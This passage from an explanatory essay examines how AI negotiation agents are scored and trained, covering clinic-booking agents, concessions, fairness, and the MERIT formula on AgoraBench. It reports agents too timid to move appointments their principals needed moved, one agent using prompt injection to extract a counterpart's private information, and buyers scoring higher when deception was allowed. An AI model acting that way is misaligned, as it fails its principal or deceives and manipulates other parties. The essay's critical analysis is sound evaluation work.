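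The same study includes a case where agents were too considerate. In a fully booked clinic, each agent had to get its urgent patient seen by a deadline, which meant moving a routine appointment and rebooking it. Many of Opus 5's agents chose a later day instead of moving anyone. Adding instructions with a firm rule against putting patients off with alternatives raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, and success also required a new appointment for the displaced patient. Paliskara and colleagues could make the agents firmer without sacrificing the other patients because their measure counted both.

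### What can a concession buy?

Giving way can serve a principal who will meet the same counterpart again. Curhan and colleagues call it relational accommodation when human negotiators give up some economic gain for goodwill. Their two-round experiment, described earlier, suggests that this can be worthwhile.

Paying 85 instead of 80 for the machine costs the buyer 5. Suppose a grateful seller might later do the company a favour worth 30, such as an urgent delivery during a shortage. The concession is worthwhile if it raises the chance of that favour by more than about 17 percentage points. An agent could use this argument to excuse almost any concession, so an evaluator should look for evidence that the seller is likely to reciprocate. The seller may instead conclude that the company always gives in, and exploit it as a player who always defects exploits one who always cooperates.

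One way to test this is to have the agent buy ten machines, one at a time, from a seller who rewards generosity and ten from a seller who exploits it, then compare its total gains. A good agent would start out friendly with both but stop making gifts to the exploiter. Goodwill between two software agents is worth nothing to the company if the seller never reads the conversation and its next agent has no memory of the gift.

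Some principals want to give something up without getting anything in return. Paliskara and colleagues tested such requests in simulated group bookings, where a user might ask to pay more than an even share so that the others could pay less. Across these and other special requests, such as ordering only a side dish, the single coordinator did what the user wanted about twice as often as the teams did. An agent that ignores an instruction to be generous also fails its principal, even though it saves money.

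### Zealous or fair?

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on Anthropic's consultations with law firms about what an agent should do if its principal hasn't mentioned fairness. According to 凤凰网, the company is also working on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another. The information comes from unnamed people, and Anthropic declined to comment. It isn't publicly known what the lawyers advised or whether the company has changed how it trains Claude.

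The case for zealous representation is that when each side has an agent pushing hard for it, both principals are looked after and neither agent has to guess what outcome would be fair. An agent that settles for less because it thinks the other side deserves more is giving away its principal's money. It also rarely knows the other side's limit, so it can easily mistake a rich counterpart for a struggling one.

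This argument is weaker when the agents are unequal, as they were in Project Deal. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who co-organised the MIT competition, told the *Financial Times* that gaps in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to people with the most resources. Telling every agent to be zealous would not narrow those gaps. Asking strong agents to go easy on weak ones might, but hardly anyone would choose an agent that did this with their money.

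A more promising compromise is to restrict *how* an agent may win rather than how much. In Vaccaro's competition, one agent tried prompt injection, slipping instructions into a message to trick its counterpart into revealing private information. An evaluator can disqualify such tactics, and lies about rival offers, without asking the agent to accept a worse price. Human agents already work under similar rules. Colliander notes that Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price, and with brokers and advisers who must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need a similar certificate, plus a test of whether they have understood their client. These checks could catch incompetence and misunderstanding, but rules against deception would still allow an agent to win a 95–5 split through an honest ultimatum.

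In some markets, whether agents are ruthless or cooperative makes little difference to the average result. In Anthropic's book swap, the ruthless agents' advantage was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, a sixth of the gain from upgrading from Haiku to Opus. But a small average difference doesn't help someone whose agent knowingly took a lower-ranked book for the sake of the group, and the result may not hold for negotiations over a salary or a house.

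### Scoring what the principal asked for

The most direct remedy is to record the principal's goals before the negotiation, including any wish to be fair, and score the agent against them. Such a wish needs to be specific enough to distinguish fairness from surrender. Suppose the company dislikes unequal gains. At a price of 70, it gains 30 and the seller gains 10. Raising the price by 1 reduces the company's gain by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so the increase is worthwhile if the company would give up more than 0.5 of its own gain to narrow the gap by 1. The company would then want to pay up to 80, where the gains are equal.

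The company would not want to pay 95, because every increase beyond 80 costs it money and widens the gap in the seller's favour. An agent that moves from 70 to 80 may be carrying out its principal's wish, but a preference for equality can't justify going on to 95.

In practice, the agent has to estimate the seller's limit, which gives a dishonest seller a new way to raise the price. If the seller convinces the agent that its limit is 80 rather than 60, an equal split seems to be 90, and the company pays 10 too much while believing it has been fair. Scoring against stated preferences also can't correct for preferences that the principal forgot to mention or that the agent misunderstood, as Anthropic's agents often did in the book swap. An agent that squeezes a desperate supplier will also get full marks if that is what the principal wants.

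### Keeping the numbers apart

Another remedy is to report the principal's gain, the joint surplus and the impasses separately, rather than combining them into one score. The impasses need dividing further, because walking away is a mistake only when a worthwhile deal was available. Here are the three agents that each negotiated 100 purchases of the machine earlier:

| Agent | Own gain per negotiation | Joint surplus achieved | Worthwhile deals missed | False agreements |
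|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 1.2 | 94% | 0 of 80 | 20 of 20 |
| Firm | 14 | 88% | 10 of 80 | 0 of 20 |
| Holds out for a price of 65 | 3.5 | 13% | 70 of 80 | 0 of 20 |

The yielding and stubborn agents both earn little, but for opposite reasons, as the other columns show. A single combined score could easily rank them as equals.

The table doesn't show how the agents got their results. A successful bluff raises an agent's own gain and leaves the joint surplus unchanged, and a low own gain might reflect a generous principal rather than a weak agent. A separate score for diligence, like Microsoft's, helps identify luck and sloppiness but not motives. An agent also usually learns from a single reward, so training it requires deciding how much one missed deal should count against one unit of surrendered surplus, which depends on the principal.

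### Training on what people prefer

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, let human judgements set the weights. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, simulates purchases in nine kinds of market, including ones with a monopoly, payment by instalments or a seller with a bad reputation. The buyer's score, called MERIT, is

1.01 × consumer surplus + 0.88 × negotiation power + 1.10 × acquisition ratio.

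Consumer surplus is the buyer's share of the joint surplus. Negotiation power is the drop from the seller's opening price, as a fraction of the gap between that price and the seller's cost. The acquisition ratio measures how similar the product bought is to the one the buyer wanted, and is 1 if they are the same. To find MERIT's weights, the researchers asked 180 people to compare pairs of negotiations and choose the better one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, MERIT predicted their choices with a score of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit alone.

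The researchers then put the formula into the agents' prompts, and the agents began to estimate the seller's cost and calculate their scores at various prices. One reasoned that if the seller's cost was $400, paying $450 would give a consumer surplus of 0.5 and a negotiation power of 0.67. The table compares this method with having the model reason before each move and with raising the buyer's offer on a fixed schedule from 50% to 100% of its budget. Results are averaged over six models buying a single product. The last column assumes that an impasse scores zero, as the published averages strongly suggest.

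| Method | Deal rate | MERIT, all negotiations | MERIT per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before each move | 96.4% | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| Fixed schedule | 36.2% | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| MERIT in the prompt | 96.6% | 1.75 | 1.81 |

The fixed schedule got excellent terms when it closed a deal, but MERIT ranks it last because it closed so few. The new prompt improved the terms without losing deals.

But MERIT goes too far in the other direction. Suppose the machine's seller opens at 140. A buyer that pays 80 gets 0.5 for consumer surplus, 0.75 for negotiation power and 1 for the product, for a weighted total of 2.27. A buyer that pays its full limit of 100 gains nothing for its company but still scores 1.55. If it pays 105, its consumer surplus counts as zero and it scores 1.49. Even a buyer that accepts 140 straight away scores 1.10 for getting the right product. Walking away scores 0, so unless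 the benchmark separately blocks purchases above the buyer's limit, the formula scores an outright surrender higher than a justified impasse. Giving zero to any deal above the limit would remove most of the reward for surrendering, and a negative score would remove all of it.

The buyer's negotiation power also rises when the seller exaggerates the opening price. If the seller had opened at 220 rather than 140, the same price of 80 would score 0.88 instead of 0.75, although the company would be no better off.

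Oh and colleagues also trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on negotiations that people had preferred. When it could choose among several products, its MERIT score rose from 0.99 to 1.46. Nearly all of this gain came from closing more deals. Its deal rate rose from 65.3% to 93.1%, while its score per deal rose only from about 1.51 to 1.57. With a single product, the training made almost no difference. A higher deal rate could come from better bargaining or from giving in more easily, and either would raise the MERIT score. The researchers report that average prices and buyers' profits are consistent with their main results, which is some reassurance.

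Buyers also scored about 0.10 higher, on average, in markets that allowed deception than in the basic market. MERIT has no penalty for lying and no term for the seller's gain. Its weights reflect what a group of strangers thought made a negotiation better, which may not be what a particular principal wants. If a company asked its agent to pay a struggling supplier a little extra, the agent would score lower for doing so.
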